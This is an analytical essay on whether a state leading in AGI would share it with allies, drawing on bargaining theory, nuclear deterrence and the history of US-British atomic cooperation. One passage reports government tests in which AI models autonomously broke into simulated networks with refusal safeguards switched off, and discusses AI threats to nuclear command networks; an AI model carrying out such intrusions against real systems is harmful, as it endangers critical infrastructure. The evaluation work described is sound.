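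In Fearon's simplest example, two gunslingers live in a town without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. They cannot agree to leave each other alone, because neither can trust the other to keep the agreement. Even meeting every day for years wouldn't help. Repeated dealings usually support cooperation because anyone who cheats risks retaliation later, but killing the other gunslinger removes that risk.

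This does not require either gunslinger to misjudge the other or to be unusually greedy. "Lack of trust arises here from the situation", Fearon writes of a related case, in which a declining state starts a war against a rising one. In 1914 the leaders of Germany and Austria-Hungary feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise that it would not press Austria too hard in the Balkans once it was stronger. But a stronger Russia could press Austria anyway, and Austria would have to accept it, so the promise would not have been credible. On this account, a declining state often fears the peace it will have to accept later rather than an attack.

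Fearon's last variant, in which states bargain over something that is itself a source of power, comes closest to contribution-based sharing. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands near Leningrad from Finland. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that neither wanted. An ally's contribution to an AGI project is somewhat similar, because the money, chips and researchers it hands over strengthen the leader in every later argument about what the ally should get back.

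Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power has to be to break a deal. Two states divide something valuable every year, and one of them expects to grow stronger. The other can fight now, while it has the advantage, and secure a share for good. To prevent this, the rising state must offer at least as much as fighting would bring. But it can credibly offer only what will be left after it takes all that its new strength allows. The deal fails when the shift in power is larger than what the two states together save by not fighting.

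For states that care enough about the future, the simplest version of this condition is

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the rise in one state's chance of winning a war and d is the fraction of the prize that the war would destroy. If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough to make the deal fail. If it would destroy half or more, no rise is large enough, because Δ would have to exceed 100 points. Small, gradual shifts need not cause trouble either, since the states can adjust the terms as they go. The danger comes from change that is large and fast, which is what people have in mind when they worry that AGI would be decisive.

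Powell's argument does not require a war. He also applies it to coups, civil wars, and officials who shield a policy from their successors. It applies when parties cannot make binding promises, power is shifting between them, and each can secure something for itself by taking a wasteful step. It can therefore apply to allies such as the United States and the Netherlands, though nobody expects them to go to war over AGI. For an ally, the wasteful step would be to keep its money and machines at home, or to build a smaller AI project of its own. The world would then pay for two projects instead of one, but the ally would at least own what its project produced.

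### What keeps a deal going from year to year

No court enforces most promises between states. States keep many of them anyway because they expect to need each other again, and a repeated game shows when this is enough. Each year that the leader honours the deal, it receives a benefit b from cooperation. If it breaks the deal, it makes a one-time gain of g, but its partners never cooperate with it again. The leader values next year's benefit at δ times this year's (δ is below 1), the following year's at δ² times, and so on. The future cooperation it would lose is therefore worth δb + δ²b + δ³b + …, which adds up to δb/(1 − δ). The leader keeps the deal as long as this is at least g.

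With δ at 0.9, the future is worth nine times b. The values of b and g below are only illustrative:

| Project | Yearly benefit b | Gain from breaking the deal g | Value of future cooperation | Does the leader keep the deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science project | 1 | 2 | 9 | Yes |
| Decisive technology | 0.2 | 20 | 1.8 | No |
| Decisive technology, partners still badly needed | 2.5 | 20 | 22.5 | Yes |

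The Space Station resembles the top row. The partners need each other every year. After the last Space Shuttle flight in 2011, NASA relied on Russian capsules to carry its astronauts until 2020. The partners also have little to gain by cheating. If NASA had seized Europe's laboratory, it would have gained some extra time for experiments but lost Europe's help in running the laboratory.

AGI could make both numbers less favorable to cooperation. The benefit of cooperation would fall if AGI did the work the partners' researchers used to do and earned the money the partners used to contribute. The gain from breaking the deal would rise, because the leader could keep all the income and would no longer have to consult anyone. In the middle row, the deal fails even with more patience. With δ at 0.99, the future is worth 99 times b, or 19.8, which is still slightly less than the gain of 20 from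 breaking the deal.

The formula overstates how stable the deal is, because it assumes that the partners can always punish a leader that cheats. The 2024 essay on relative gains points out that if one side can eliminate the other, there is no second round. A leader with a decisive advantage would not have to eliminate its allies. It could pressure them into continuing to supply what it wanted, and then it would not even lose b by breaking the deal.

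The terms proposed in *Who's Driving?* face the same difficulty. Under those terms, cooperation beats cheating as long as states can verify what others are doing, control who joins, and impose sanctions that increase in steps. This could work well while the members need one another, but it is hard to see who would impose the sanctions after one member had gained a decisive advantage. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's ideas to AI, adds that other states would find it very attractive if the country that built the technology could guarantee to share the wealth and leave them alone. They object because it cannot give that guarantee, and need not object to the technology itself.

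### Paying first and collecting later

Partners in an AGI project would pay for the data centres and supply the chips before anyone knew whether the project would work. They would collect their share after it had worked, when the project's leader needed them least. A mining company investing in a foreign country has the same problem. It has a strong position before it starts, because the government wants the investment, but it cannot move the mine once it is dug, and the government can then raise the royalties.

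Partners who foresee this will withhold their contributions. Suppose the partner in the earlier example contributes 4 and receives benefits worth 12, which gives its gain of 8. If it thinks the chance of the leader keeping its word is less than one in three, it does better to contribute nothing. The leader then gains 9 instead of 10, and the partner gains nothing instead of 8. Both lose because the leader cannot make its promise believable, even if it intends to keep it. Since the leader loses only 1, it may not try hard to become believable.

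Paying for one cluster at a time, as in Belfield's plan, limits how much a partner has at risk at any moment. This protects partners only while the leader needs another payment, and they may not know which payment is the last, because a model that turns out to be good enough to improve itself could make the next cluster unnecessary. A partner could instead demand safeguards before it pays anything, such as arrangements that make it hard for the leader to run the finished model without its allies' consent.

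### Promises by a country that will have changed

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe two further reasons to doubt a leader's promises. They ask whether the United States could convince adversaries such as China that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that those countries would not start a war to stop it. Much of the analysis also applies to allies, although their fears are usually milder, such as losing access or having to accept worse terms.

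The "power shift problem" is that evidence from today may not apply to a world in which the United States is far more powerful. Its past conduct was that of a country that needed trade and allies. Penalties that seem heavy now may also deter it less later. If AGI makes the American economy several times larger, the threat of losing a $100 billion deposit would do little to deter the United States from breaking its word.

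Reputation, the usual reason to keep a promise, would matter less to a dominant country. Foreign governments punish a country that breaks its word by treating it worse in later dealings, which a dominant country might hardly notice. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to adversaries if the country seemed to benefit, though voters may care more about promises to Canada or Britain. Patell and Guest think the country would still have some reason to keep its word, since breaking it would mean ruling as a tyrant when it might have been widely admired, but they doubt that this alone would be enough to make it do so.

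The type shift problem is that a state's intentions can change. Models of bargaining usually give each state a fixed "type", such as peaceful or aggressive, which other states try to guess from its behaviour. A real government's type changes when its leaders are replaced or change their minds, and the prospect of great power may itself change it. This adds to Fearon's commitment problem, which arises even when every state's motives stay the same. The difficulty is obvious for allies, because a ten-year project would span at least three American presidential terms, and a successor would almost certainly have to honour the agreement that an earlier president signed.

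Early generosity would be weak evidence that a state will keep sharing. Patell and Guest explain that a sacrifice is convincing only if a state with bad intentions would not make it. With AGI, a state that planned to exploit its advantage would have the most to gain from being trusted, so it would make the sacrifice too. Allies would welcome an American offer to pay for most of the first data centre, but they would learn very little from it about who will be able to use later ones.

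Patell and Guest are more hopeful when they drop the assumption that everyone is certain what will happen. An adversary may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain one, or that the United States would abuse it. Starting a war on a guess is reckless, so some reassurance on top of these doubts may be enough to keep the peace. Doubt is less helpful with allies. An ally can easily decline to contribute on a guess, so it needs more confidence in the leader's good intentions to contribute than an adversary needs to refrain from war.

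### When the argument fails

The case against sharing rests on assumptions that may be false. The most important is that AGI brings a large and sudden shift in power. If AGI spreads through the economy over twenty years, or if rivals can catch up within two, Powell's condition for failure may never hold and the leader may still need allies. The argument also assumes that success makes the partners' contributions unnecessary. If the leader needs new chips and chipmaking machines every year, b stays high, as in the last row of the table on repeated deals.

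A leader that wishes its allies well has a k of zero or below, which removes the relative-gains objection to sharing. The commitment problem remains, because the allies also have to trust the leader's successors.

The leader could also let its partners grow stronger too, as it does. Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to give away some of its new strength, since this makes others less likely to attack it. In the old European balance of power, states that gained territory were expected to let their neighbours make compensating gains, and sometimes they did. A leader that at every stage gave allies working models and the chips to run them would not need them to trust it at the end. But it would give up much of AGI's positional value, so this would appeal only to a leader that badly needed its allies' help or feared something worse than losing its lead.

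Finally, g depends on what the leader has promised. The power shift makes penalties matter less to the leader, but it also makes some promises easier to keep. A country that AGI had made enormously rich could easily let allies use an older model or pay them a modest dividend. If breaking such a promise would gain it only 1, even a yearly benefit of 0.2 would be enough to keep the deal going, because the future benefits would be worth 1.8. A promise of control is different, because the leader would give up more by keeping it as the technology became more powerful. A veto is therefore the promise the leader would later have most reason to break. Allies who settled for use and income might well get what they were promised, for as long as the leader gave up little by providing it.

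## Would AGI give one state a decisive advantage?

A country can be far richer and stronger than another and still be unable to coerce it. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said on the 80,000 Hours podcast, and American conventional forces are far superior. But the United States has little power to coerce Russia on any issue over which Russia would risk nuclear war. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets two conditions for AI to give a state a decisive military advantage. AI must increase that state's military power too suddenly for others to keep up, and it must remove nuclear-armed rivals' ability to threaten retaliation.

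Katzke and Futerman were writing about superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly every mental task. AGI only has to match skilled people. Most of those who expect AGI to give one state a decisive advantage expect it to lead quickly to much stronger AI.

### Four routes to dominance

The quickest way for a state to gain a decisive advantage from AGI would be to use it for AI research. The state could run many thousands of copies as researchers to build a better AGI, which would then work on the next. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that if the best AI also improves AI fastest, the leader's advantage can only grow. Faster research would also make a head start more important. If two states follow the same path six months apart, the leader is ahead by its last six months of progress. At twenty times today's speed, that would equal ten years of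 progress at today's speed.

The leader could also use its systems to break into other countries' computer networks, including those that carry orders to nuclear forces.

AGI might also give one state a decisive advantage through new weapons and defences. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest that AI might reveal where missile submarines and mobile launchers are hiding. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) explains how a state might then disarm a nuclear power. The attacker would have to stop its enemy from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept any missiles that survived, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to kill millions of people. Pimpale argues that cost, not physics, has prevented this. By the mid-2030s, AI that did most of the engineering could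 make military hardware ten times cheaper. The state leading in AI might then afford radar satellites to spot submarines' wakes, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

Pimpale's figures imply a smaller saving. At two American rocket companies, research and administration make up between 50% and 70% of spending, so making both free would cut costs by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to make production three to five times cheaper. Even a tenfold saving might not be enough for missile defence. In Pimpale's example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, so the saving would only make the prices equal. Defence becomes a bargain in the example after the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, to $100,000.

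The fourth route, very fast economic growth, could make up for the weakness of the third, because a much richer attacker could win even at equal prices by buying more. Forethought describes a future in which the United States might produce 99% of world output. It produces about a quarter now, so its economy would have to grow roughly 300-fold relative to everyone else's, or double a little over eight times. If it doubled every year while other economies stood still, this would take about eight years. Even growth that fast would give rivals several years' notice.

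### What current models can do

The most direct evidence concerns cyber operations. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, builds simulated company networks and has AI models attack them. The hardest, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted way in, and its builders reviewed the design for security, according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. No model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*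 (2026).

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The safeguards hardly matter here, because a government that controlled the model could remove them. The missing security team matters more, because in Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not succeed against fully hardened targets, and nuclear command networks are presumably among the best protected. Still, these models have improved so quickly since April that nobody should rely on such targets staying out of reach.

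### Why a lead must also prevent retaliation

A nuclear power deters attack through its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate even after an enemy's most damaging strike. To overcome this deterrent, an attacker must reduce the damage it expects from retaliation to a level it would accept. A lead in AI does not by itself achieve this.

Suppose a rival has 1,000 warheads. The attacker destroys 95% of them on the ground or at sea, and its defences stop 90% of the rest. Five warheads still get through, enough to devastate five cities. The expected number is

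N(1 − p)(1 − m)

where N is the size of the arsenal, p is the share the attacker destroys and m is the share of the remainder it intercepts. To bring the number down to a tenth of a warhead, p and m would both have to be 99%. A lead in AI, however large, helps only as far as it raises these two shares.

Averages also hide some of the danger. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each of ten submarines still has about a one in ten chance of missing at least one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a formula for when a first strike is worth the risk. Leaving out the cost of the strike itself, it is

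V > (1 − π)D/π

Here V is the value of winning, π is the chance of disarming the rival completely, and D is the damage if the attempt fails. With a 90% chance of success, an attempt is worthwhile only if V is more than a ninth of D. A reckless ruler might accept that gamble, but most would not if D meant losing several large cities, especially since nobody could test whether the 90% was right. The paper concludes that this reasoning would not apply to AGI, but only because it assumes that whoever gets AGI first will dominate in every domain.

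Patell and Guest report a similar conclusion from a forthcoming manuscript by Coates. A decisive advantage would require many demanding technical conditions to hold at once, and Coates thinks a state is unlikely to gain one just by being the only state with powerful AI.

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, went through the technical conditions in a 2025 article for *Foreign Affairs* and in the 80,000 Hours interview:

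| Part of the deterrent | How AI could help an attacker | What could still defeat the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Combine sonar, magnetic and satellite data to find faint traces | Huge and noisy oceans, jamming, recordings that imitate a submarine |
| Mobile launchers | Search satellite images faster and narrow the area to bomb | Netting over roads, dummy launchers, faster trucks, attacks on satellites |
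| Command networks | Break in and delay orders | Separate backup systems, bunkers 700 metres deep, orders prepared in advance |
| Missiles in flight | Predict their paths and tell warheads from decoys | Mass launches, cheap decoys, delivery by undersea drone or smuggling |

Many of these countermeasures are cheap and need no advanced AI, and some were in place long before AI mattered. For example, British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. The attacker would also have to defeat every part of the deterrent at almost the same moment, without a rehearsal. Lalwani doubts that a president would simply accept an AI system's assurance that it had found every Chinese nuclear weapon.

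James Fearon, whose work on commitment problems underlies part of the case against sharing, argues that even a superintelligence would have limits (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, published by RAND). It could not predict which way a general would attack if the general decided by tossing a coin in private. It could design an excellent drone, but people would still have to build factories to make it and retrain an army to use it. Fearon also thinks economic growth would give a country much less military power over a nuclear state than it once did. North Korea has a minuscule economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

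*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) replies that people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon had anticipated a similar argument, and answered that if AGI might do anything that physics allows, no discussion of policy gets very far. Racing to build it would make little sense either, since nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. The gorilla comparison is a good reason not to be certain that deterrence will survive, but not a reason to expect a particular state to break it.

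Speed is a more serious difficulty for the sceptics, because some countermeasures, such as designing a quieter submarine, take years, even if others, such as putting netting over roads, are quick. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could leave a rival vulnerable before it had time to respond. A milder case occurred between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy could for a time track Soviet submarines fairly well, though never well enough for a disarming strike. Of the four parts of the deterrent, Winter-Levy and Lalwani worried most about command networks, and the Zero Energy result strengthens that worry.

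Nuclear deterrence also offers little protection to most of the allies who might join an AGI project. Britain and France have their own nuclear weapons, but Japan, Canada, South Korea and the Netherlands do not. American AGI could therefore give the United States great power over its allies even if China and Russia remained safe. But the United States has had nuclear weapons for eighty years without using them to rule Canada, and it would probably care more about keeping a lead over China than over Canada. If the United States could not make China obey even as the sole owner of AGI, it would have less to lose by sharing AGI with allies.

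### How long would a lead last?

A decisive advantage also depends on how far behind everyone else is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine AI progress as a series of capability levels. People who favour a race tend to assume that some level gives its holder power over anyone even one level behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it at least as plausible that the leader would need to be at, say, level 30 with its rivals at level 15. If AI advanced two levels a year, a six-month lead would put the leader only one level ahead. AI would have to advance thirty levels a year for the same lead to put it fifteen levels ahead.

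Leads in 2026 were mostly short. In the spring, the AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had been the first model to complete the smaller simulated network. GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten attempts and Mythos in three, according to gentic.news. Both companies are American, so this shows how fast one company can catch up with another, but not how fast a country can. By late 2026, though, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, came from China and were only months behind the best American models.

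Followers can catch up by training a model on a stronger model's answers (distillation) or by stealing the stronger model's weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which only the top level keeps out the most capable states. They put AI companies at level two or three. A government that feared falling permanently behind could also sabotage the leader's data centres.

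A lead of some months is reassuring only while progress stays near its current speed. The evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research is mixed. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that extra computing power may bring diminishing returns, which would help followers, but that AI might find more efficient ways to train AI, which would help the leader. So far, AI seems to be making researchers more productive without producing the runaway lead the first route requires.

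### In which futures does the objection hold?

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), which Winter-Levy later wrote with Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil, covers the choices facing America's allies and other middle powers. It sorts possible futures by how fast the best AI improves and by the "frontier premium", meaning how much better the top models are than free or inexpensive ones. The four resulting scenarios are Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Chokepoint World. Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large frontier premium.

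They were not asking whether states would share an AGI project, but the same two variables help to answer that question:

| Progress | Gap | Does the objection to sharing hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | Yes. The leader has something very valuable and can withhold it |
| Fast | Small | Mostly not. Allies can soon get something nearly as good elsewhere |
| Slow | Large | Partly. The lead is valuable, but rivals have time to protect their deterrents |
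| Slow | Small | No. The leader has little worth withholding |

In Chokepoint World, a few companies stop rivals from copying their models and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Winter-Levy et al. point out that the United States would then have both the incentive and the capacity to restrict access, and they see early signs of this in its brief restrictions of June 2026. Allies would also want a share most in this future, because no cheaper alternative would meet their needs. If the lead is small, the leader gives up little by sharing, but allies have little reason to pay billions for a part in the project.

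The evidence from late 2026 is consistent with rapid progress and a fairly small gap. The gap could widen if companies learned to protect their models or if AI began to speed up AI research. A government deciding whether to found an AGI project has to allow for a wider gap, since the project would run for years.

### Governments act on what they expect

Even if Fearon is right, officials may not believe him. In the earlier example, the leader gained 10 by sharing AGI and 9 by going alone. Suppose the leader also thinks that going alone might give it a decisive advantage, worth another 100, which it would lose by sharing. It should then share only if it puts the chance of that advantage below 1%. So a president who thinks the sceptics are probably right may still refuse to share. The Pentagon reasoned similarly in 1987, when it resisted a veto over the Space Station despite having no definite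 military plan for it.

AI progress is also hard to observe from outside. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how Britain and the United States detected a secret Soviet nuclear test with aircraft that collected radioactive particles on paper filters, though some senior American officials still doubted the result. An unusually successful training run would leave no such particles, so rivals might overestimate a lead or miss one.

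A state that leads in AGI can face many of the dangers of a decisive advantage without having one, because rivals may act on mistaken beliefs. In the RAND collection, Karl Mueller stresses that a government may attack a rival's AGI project because it fears a disarming strike, even if no such strike is possible. Pimpale expects nuclear powers that fear for their deterrents to build more weapons and rely more on launch on warning, long before anyone has built the new satellites or interceptors.

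### Valuable but not decisive

*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term "subnuclear dominance" for an outcome between total dominance and an ordinary commercial product. A state with subnuclear dominance could project power widely and subdue its adversaries, but it could not escape nuclear retaliation. For example, the United States might be able to read most of its rivals' communications and win a conventional naval battle, but still not dare to invade China. This outcome seems more likely than total dominance, at least in AGI's first years, because leads are short and nuclear deterrents are hard to defeat.

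Sharing would be easier in this case. Because no threshold separates total success from failure, giving allies a little more would reduce the leader's lead only slightly. The leader would still face a dangerous rival, so it would want its allies' bases, money and technology. In the repeated game, if the leader would gain 20 by breaking the deal, cooperation has to bring it at least 2.2 a year to be worth keeping up. If AGI is less than decisive and the gain is only 5, about 0.6 a year is enough.

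The leading state would still have reasons to limit what it shares. The United States restricted access to spacecraft designs that could never have given it a decisive advantage, and it would probably guard an AGI's weights at least as closely if the AGI could break into foreign networks. It might therefore let allies use the model but not control it. An ally without nuclear weapons would also have to consider that an AGI too weak to coerce China might still be strong enough to coerce the ally.

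## What happened when allies contributed to strategic technologies?

Allies have helped the United States build several technologies that its armed forces wanted far more than a space station, including the atomic bomb, the F-35 fighter, the Intelsat communications satellites and systems for intercepting foreign signals. For each of these four, we can ask what the partners contributed, what the United States promised them, what they received, and whether it still needed them afterwards. The bomb deserves the most attention because it came closest to giving one state a decisive advantage, and because the partnership to build it is the only one of the four that the United States broke off.

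### Britain's shrinking contribution to the bomb

Britain initially led research on the atomic bomb. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need between 1 and 10 kilograms of uranium-235, when most physicists had assumed tons. A British committee reported in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, perhaps in as little as two years, and its findings helped persuade President Roosevelt to speed up American work. That October he suggested to Churchill running the project jointly. Churchill took two months to reply, and the programmes stayed separate.

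By the summer of 1942 the Americans had overtaken the British. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British project, warned Churchill in July that its early work was a "dwindling asset" and that Britain would soon have little to bring to a merger. The scientists who ran the American programme had already decided they could do without British help. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, thought that the United States was doing nine-tenths of the work and should share no more than it had to. The United States began to withhold information, Britain stopped sending scientists in retaliation, and the exchange ended.

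Britain then estimated that building its own bomb would take about 20,000 workers, half a million tons of steel and up to five years, in the middle of a war. Its officials decided to approach the Americans again. They succeeded partly because Churchill pressed Roosevelt in person and partly because the Americans had found that they still wanted a few British physicists, especially James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron. Britain joined as a junior partner with a few specialists to offer, though it could have joined as an equal a year and a half earlier.

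### What Roosevelt promised

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943) on 19 August 1943. It gave Britain a surprising amount of control. The two countries agreed never to use the bomb against each other, and each needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to pass information to third parties. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian would agree on the programme of work and divide scarce materials.

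Britain gave up its claim to income in return. Because the United States was bearing most of the cost, the American president would decide what post-war industrial or commercial advantages Britain could have. Scientists working on the same research in both countries would share their results fully, but the committee would decide case by case what to share about building and running large plants. Britain therefore had a strong right over the use of the weapon but a weak right to the knowledge needed to make it. Belfield's plan for AGI is nearly the reverse, offering allies use and some income but very little control.

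Britain and Canada contributed as they had agreed. British teams worked on two methods of separating uranium, and four members of the British mission led groups at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Canada supplied and refined uranium and housed a joint laboratory in Montreal that designed reactors. The Americans let the Montreal scientists see data from research reactors but told them nothing about the chemistry of plutonium or the reactors that produced it for bombs.

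The consent clause worked once, on 4 July 1945, when the British representative on the committee agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. This was an easy test because both governments wanted the same thing.

Roosevelt had made a broader promise by then. In September 1944, he and Churchill signed a short memorandum at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, agreeing to continue full collaboration for military and commercial purposes after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Roosevelt died the following April, and the officials responsible for the bomb had no authenticated copy. Stimson had to ask the British for one, which came with a note from Churchill, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. The American copy turned up years later among naval papers, apparently because someone had assumed that "Tube Alloys", the British code name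 for the project, referred to ships' guns or boilers.

### How the United States withdrew

In November 1945 Clement Attlee, who had recently become Britain's prime minister, obtained a new promise when President Truman and the Canadian prime minister joined him in signing a statement that they wanted "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. They were soon arguing over what those words meant, according to Gordon Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal State Department history.

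Britain had announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and asked for American designs. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own work during the war to help the joint project and was now entitled to the results. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science. He said nobody had told him it meant helping Britain build plants, and that he had not signed it on that understanding.

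American officials gave other reasons for refusing. They would have to register a new agreement under the United Nations Charter, and publishing it might disrupt talks on international control of the bomb (the Baruch Plan). They also doubted that anyone should build plutonium reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain. These worries may well have been sincere, but all of them were reasons to keep the designs in the United States.

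Congress then wrote the refusal into law with the McMahon Act, which Truman signed in August 1946. The act barred the government from giving foreigners secret information about atomic weapons or the production of their materials. Most members of Congress had never heard of the wartime agreements, but they knew that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at the Montreal laboratory, had spied for the Soviet Union. After the act took effect, British scientists still in the United States could no longer see papers they had written days before. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb.

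The United States withdrew from some cooperation but kept sharing the supply of uranium ore, because it needed ore. Attlee complained to Truman that the Americans were willing to cooperate on raw materials, where they gained, but much less willing where Britain would benefit. The allies, the committee and the year were the same in both cases. The difference was whether the leading state still needed something.

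### Uranium and the consent clause

Uranium should have given Britain bargaining power with the United States. Most of the ore came from the Belgian Congo, and in July 1946 Britain and the United States agreed to split new supplies equally. Britain had no working plants yet, so its half piled up. By late 1947 it had about 3,200 tons in store, while the American bomb programme needed 2,547 tons a year and was running short.

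The American government reopened talks to end the wartime agreements, move the British stockpile, obtain more ore and remove sources of friction, according to Lovett's top-secret *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948) to the Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy. Its aims did not include restoring cooperation on bomb designs. Members of Congress had learned of the consent clause in May 1947. Lovett later recalled that Senators Vandenberg and Hickenlooper in particular had been very disturbed by it and had pressed for its removal, according to a note by Arneson attached to Jessup's *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* (1950).

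The settlement of January 1948 gave the United States almost everything it wanted. The text, published in the State Department's Foreign Relations of the United States (1948), cancelled the earlier agreements except a few on patents, ore and international control. The United States would receive all the Congo's ore for two years and could draw on the British stockpile if it needed more. Britain lost its say over the use of the bomb. It gained an exchange of information in nine agreed areas, within the limits of American law, which in practice meant the McMahon Act.

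Lovett called the terms on information "heavily loaded in our favor". He was speaking to legislators who wanted to hear that, but Arneson's later account supports him. The United States later obtained most of the available ore and shared less information than Britain wanted.

Britain gave up its one scarce input for little in return, even though its negotiators had arrived under Cabinet orders not to ship any of the uranium stockpile. Lovett says the Americans changed the negotiators' minds by arguing that nobody in the West would be safe if American bomb production suffered. Britain relied on those bombs for its own defence, so withholding uranium would have weakened its protector. It also badly needed American economic aid, which Congress was debating at the time. A partner that supplies something the leader cannot easily replace may still have little leverage if it depends on the leader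 for more important things.

Attlee tried to recover the lost right in December 1950, during the Korean War, after Truman's remarks to the press about the bomb had alarmed him. According to Jessup's record, Truman promised Attlee that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. Truman said no, because writing down a man's word did not make it any better. His advisers then drafted a weaker public statement, saying only that he wished to keep Attlee informed. They also asked the British to delete the original promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they exchanged with the Americans but kept it in their own files.

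### What brought sharing back in 1958

The Americans resumed talks with Britain in 1947 because they needed uranium, but they did not resume sharing weapon designs. New mines had made ore plentiful by the 1950s, so the need for uranium cannot explain why they started sharing designs again in 1958.

Britain's own bomb, tested in October 1952, mattered more. British scientists had built it using what they learned at Los Alamos, and after the test an American refusal to share could only make British weapons later and more expensive. But the test did not change American policy by itself. The atomic energy law of 1954 let the government give allies the information they needed to train with atomic weapons and defend against them, as Eisenhower (1954) explained in *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*. The law did not let the government share weapon designs.

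The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October 1957. Three weeks later Eisenhower and Harold Macmillan, by then prime minister, issued the *Declaration of Common Purpose* (The American Presidency Project, 1957), and Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the law. The historian John Baylis notes that Eisenhower considered the McMahon Act a mistake even before Sputnik. The launch seems to have mattered mainly because it frightened Congress into agreeing.

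US Congress' *Public Law 85-479* (1958) let the president transfer weapon parts, and nuclear material for making weapons, only to a country that had made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". A bulletin of the Federation of American Scientists reported that the Senate understood this to mean only Britain. Canada had been a partner since 1943, but it had never built a bomb, so it did not qualify. Eligibility therefore depended on a country's existing weapons capability rather than its wartime contribution.

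Sputnik and Britain's own bomb both seem to have been necessary for Britain to get American help with bomb designs. Sputnik frightened all of America's allies, but only the one with a bomb got this help. Britain had already had a bomb for five years before Sputnik, and in that time it got very little. Even together, the two causes may not have been enough. France tested a bomb in 1960 but received no comparable help until the 1970s, when the United States began to assist it secretly. American governments trusted Britain more, and Charles de Gaulle's France did not want to depend on the United States.

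Britain also tried to look more advanced than it was. The London Review of Books' *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff* argues that none of its 1957 tests was of a true hydrogen bomb, and that they were meant as much to impress the United States as to develop a weapon. Most later accounts accept that the test of 8 November was genuine, but that test came two weeks after the declaration, so Eisenhower had promised to share before Britain had shown that it could build a hydrogen bomb.

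Eisenhower told Congress that it was "wasteful in the extreme" for allies to spend talent and money on problems their friends had already solved (Eisenhower (1958), in *Special Message to the Congress Transmitting Agreement With the United Kingdom*). That had been just as true in 1946, but by 1958 Britain had something to trade. The two countries first met to exchange weapons information that August, and the State Department's *Letter From Acting AEC Chairman to Eisenhower* reports that some of what the British disclosed closely matched what the Americans told them. Britain soon began to build warheads based on an American design.

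Macmillan also recovered limited control. *A matter of joint decision*, a history of the Murphy–Dean agreement, describes the procedures the two governments agreed in June 1958 for consulting each other before using American nuclear forces based in Britain, or British forces carrying American warheads. This arrangement was much narrower than the 1943 right, which had covered every atomic bomb. It applied to forces for which Britain still supplied airfields or crews.

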